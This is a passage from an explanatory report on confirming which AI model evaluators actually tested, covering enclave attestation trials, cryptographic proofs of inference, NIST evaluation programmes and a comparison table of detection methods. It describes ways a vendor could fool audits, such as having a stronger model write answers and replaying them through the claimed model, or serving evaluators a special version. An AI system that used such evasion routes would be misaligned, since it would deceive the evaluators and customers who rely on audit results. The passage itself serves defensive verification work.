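Attestation lets outsiders check what software a computer is running without trusting its owner. It relies on an enclave, a protected environment whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the cloud company can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds secret keys into each chip and publishes certificates that identify genuine ones. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator and a vendor can use an enclave together:

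1. When the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it.
2. The evaluator and the vendor each send a random number. The chip signs the hashes together with that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can work out what the hashes should be.
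4. The vendor sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

This keeps both the questions and the weights secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also establishes the model's identity by having the enclave hash the model, the test code and the questions, and publish the hashes with the score. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded a model with the audited hash and signs the reply, which gives the customer evidence that the reply came from the audited model.

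Their prototype was expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave also had too little memory for the full Llama-3.1-8B model, so the team used a 4-bit version with a shorter context. This lowered the MMLU score to 51.4%, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on a GPU.

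Newer GPUs have their own enclave features, which have removed most of the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with well-configured software, but 30–40% with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so independent measurements would be useful.

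Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that it won't collude with the cloud company. Researchers have also broken into enclaves, for example by exploiting side channels (clues, such as timing, that leak from a computation).

The method has had two notable trials with AI companies. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried it with UK AISI and Anthropic, using the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of public data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes, most of it spent agreeing on what to run. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds.

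The 2026 trial used Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluation institute AVERI tested it on unused questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. The setup hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. The partners published no score. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report.

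Trask and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so AVERI had to accept software it couldn't fully inspect. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build requires a private signing key. Google owned the model and supplied the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report that helped confirm the cloud was secure. An enclave is most convincing when different organisations have these roles.

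The trial was also small by frontier standards. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the cheapest model in an older family and fitted on a single H100. The largest models need many connected chips, and the team next aims to extend the method to such clusters.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. The vendor first publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that binds the vendor to them without revealing them. For each answer, the vendor then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given input. A verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole computation.

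A simpler check shows how this is possible. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. To check that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

**A(Br) = Cr**

To check that the product of matrices A and B is C, a verifier can pick a vector r of random numbers from a large range and compare A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a trillion steps, but this test takes about 300 million. Proof systems apply related random checks to the whole model and use cryptography to hide the weights.

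Producing these proofs used to be too slow to be practical. *DiFR* cites a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs that take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. On a GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour, a proof for about 16,000 tokens costs 28 cents, so proving 210 answers of this length would cost about $59. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more because it requires far more computation per token.

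Vendors can save time by proving only part of each run. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the vendor commits to the intermediate results of every part of the model, and the verifier then chooses which parts the vendor must prove. On a small model, proving seven of 47 parts took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. On a 70-billion-parameter model, a check would have only a 3 in 161 chance of finding a single faulty part. A vendor that swapped the whole model would be much easier to catch, since every part would be wrong.

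The proofs in that system apply to a simplified version of the model that uses different arithmetic. The simplified version's most likely next token matched the original's only about 85% of the time, so a proof about it can't establish what the original model would have scored.

Other methods are much faster but offer weaker guarantees. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports an overhead of 0.97% for the vendor and 0.12% for the verifier. *DiFR* points out a gap in methods that check only a model's internal values. A vendor could have a better model write an answer, run the claimed model over the finished text and submit the values from that second run. The check would pass because the claimed model had processed the answer, even though it hadn't written it.

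Outsiders can check answers from open-weight models with far fewer resources. The evaluator publishes the answers, settings and random seed, and another team runs the answers through its own copy of the weights. With the same seed, over 98% of the tokens the second team gets should match the published ones. *DiFR* can detect 4-bit quantisation from 300 tokens, although small temperature changes are harder to detect when the two teams use different chips. If CAISI released this data for its public benchmarks, others could check whether its recorded GLM-5.2 answers came from the weights and settings it reported.

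### Two American public programmes

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, signed on 27 March 2026. They will use PySyft, the OpenMined software from the Gemini trial, to study how to test AI when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. The announcement doesn't mention proving that a tested model is the one on sale, though enclaves could help with that too. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

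NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, launched in July 2026, mainly protects test items from developers. Outside organisations supply a task and unpublished data, and developers submit models for NIST to test. The developers don't see the data, so they can't train on it. NIST promises to protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government data, but developers have to trust it to do so.

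The programme began with three image tasks. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), 10,000 on genetic variants and 3,000 on recognising public safety events. If a model made errors in 10% of the genetics trials, the standard error of that rate would be only 0.3 percentage points. At launch, NIST had results from one example model. The *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new tasks.

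NIST tests every model on the same data with the same metrics, which makes the comparisons fairer. But it promises to publish only each model's name and the dataset, task, metric, scores and uncertainty (NIST, 2026). Without a version or hash, a customer can't confirm that the model on sale is the one NIST tested.

### Which checks catch which failures

The next table shows whether these methods can detect a model changed without notice, a hidden system prompt, or a vendor that gives evaluators a better version than its customers get.

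| Method | Changed model | Hidden prompt | Better version for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs | Only by preserving answers to compare | No | No |
| Control questions | Often, if the change affects the replies | Only if the prompt changes after the first batch | Only if ordinary accounts send them too |
| Preserved versions | Can confirm a suspected change | Only if the vendor restores and discloses the prompt | No |
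| Signed statements | Yes, if the vendor is honest | Yes, if honest and the statement covers the full prompt | Only if honest and customers get statements too |
| Attestation | Yes, if it includes the model's hash | Yes, if it covers the code that builds the prompt | Only if it covers customers' replies |
| Cryptographic proofs | Yes, for the parts proved | Yes, if the proof covers the full input | Only if customers' replies have proofs too |

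Control questions are the only practical way to check whether a closed model has changed without the vendor's cooperation. They are poor at detecting hidden prompts, because a prompt that was there from the start affects every batch equally. A signed hash of the full prompt would show when the prompt changed without disclosing its wording, but an evaluator needs to see the text or run a test without it to learn how it affects a score.

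The hardest failure to catch is a vendor giving evaluators a special version of a model, because even perfect evidence from the evaluator's own session doesn't show what customers get. *KBF* (2026) notes that a service may choose a model according to the user's account, the time or its current load. If a vendor gives 5% of its accounts a weaker model, an auditor with ten randomly chosen accounts has a 40% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would need 59 accounts to raise that chance to 95%, and sending more questions from the same ten wouldn't help.

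Auditors could recruit volunteers to send the control questions from their own accounts, or use *IMMACULATE*'s method of asking for proof after the reply. The check in *Attestable Audits* would let every customer compare the hash of the model that answered with the hash of the one the government tested. The speed penalty on new chips is small enough to make this practical, but the vendor would have to run its whole public service in enclaves. CAISI would also have to test the public version, because the configuration customers use would never match one with the safeguards switched off.
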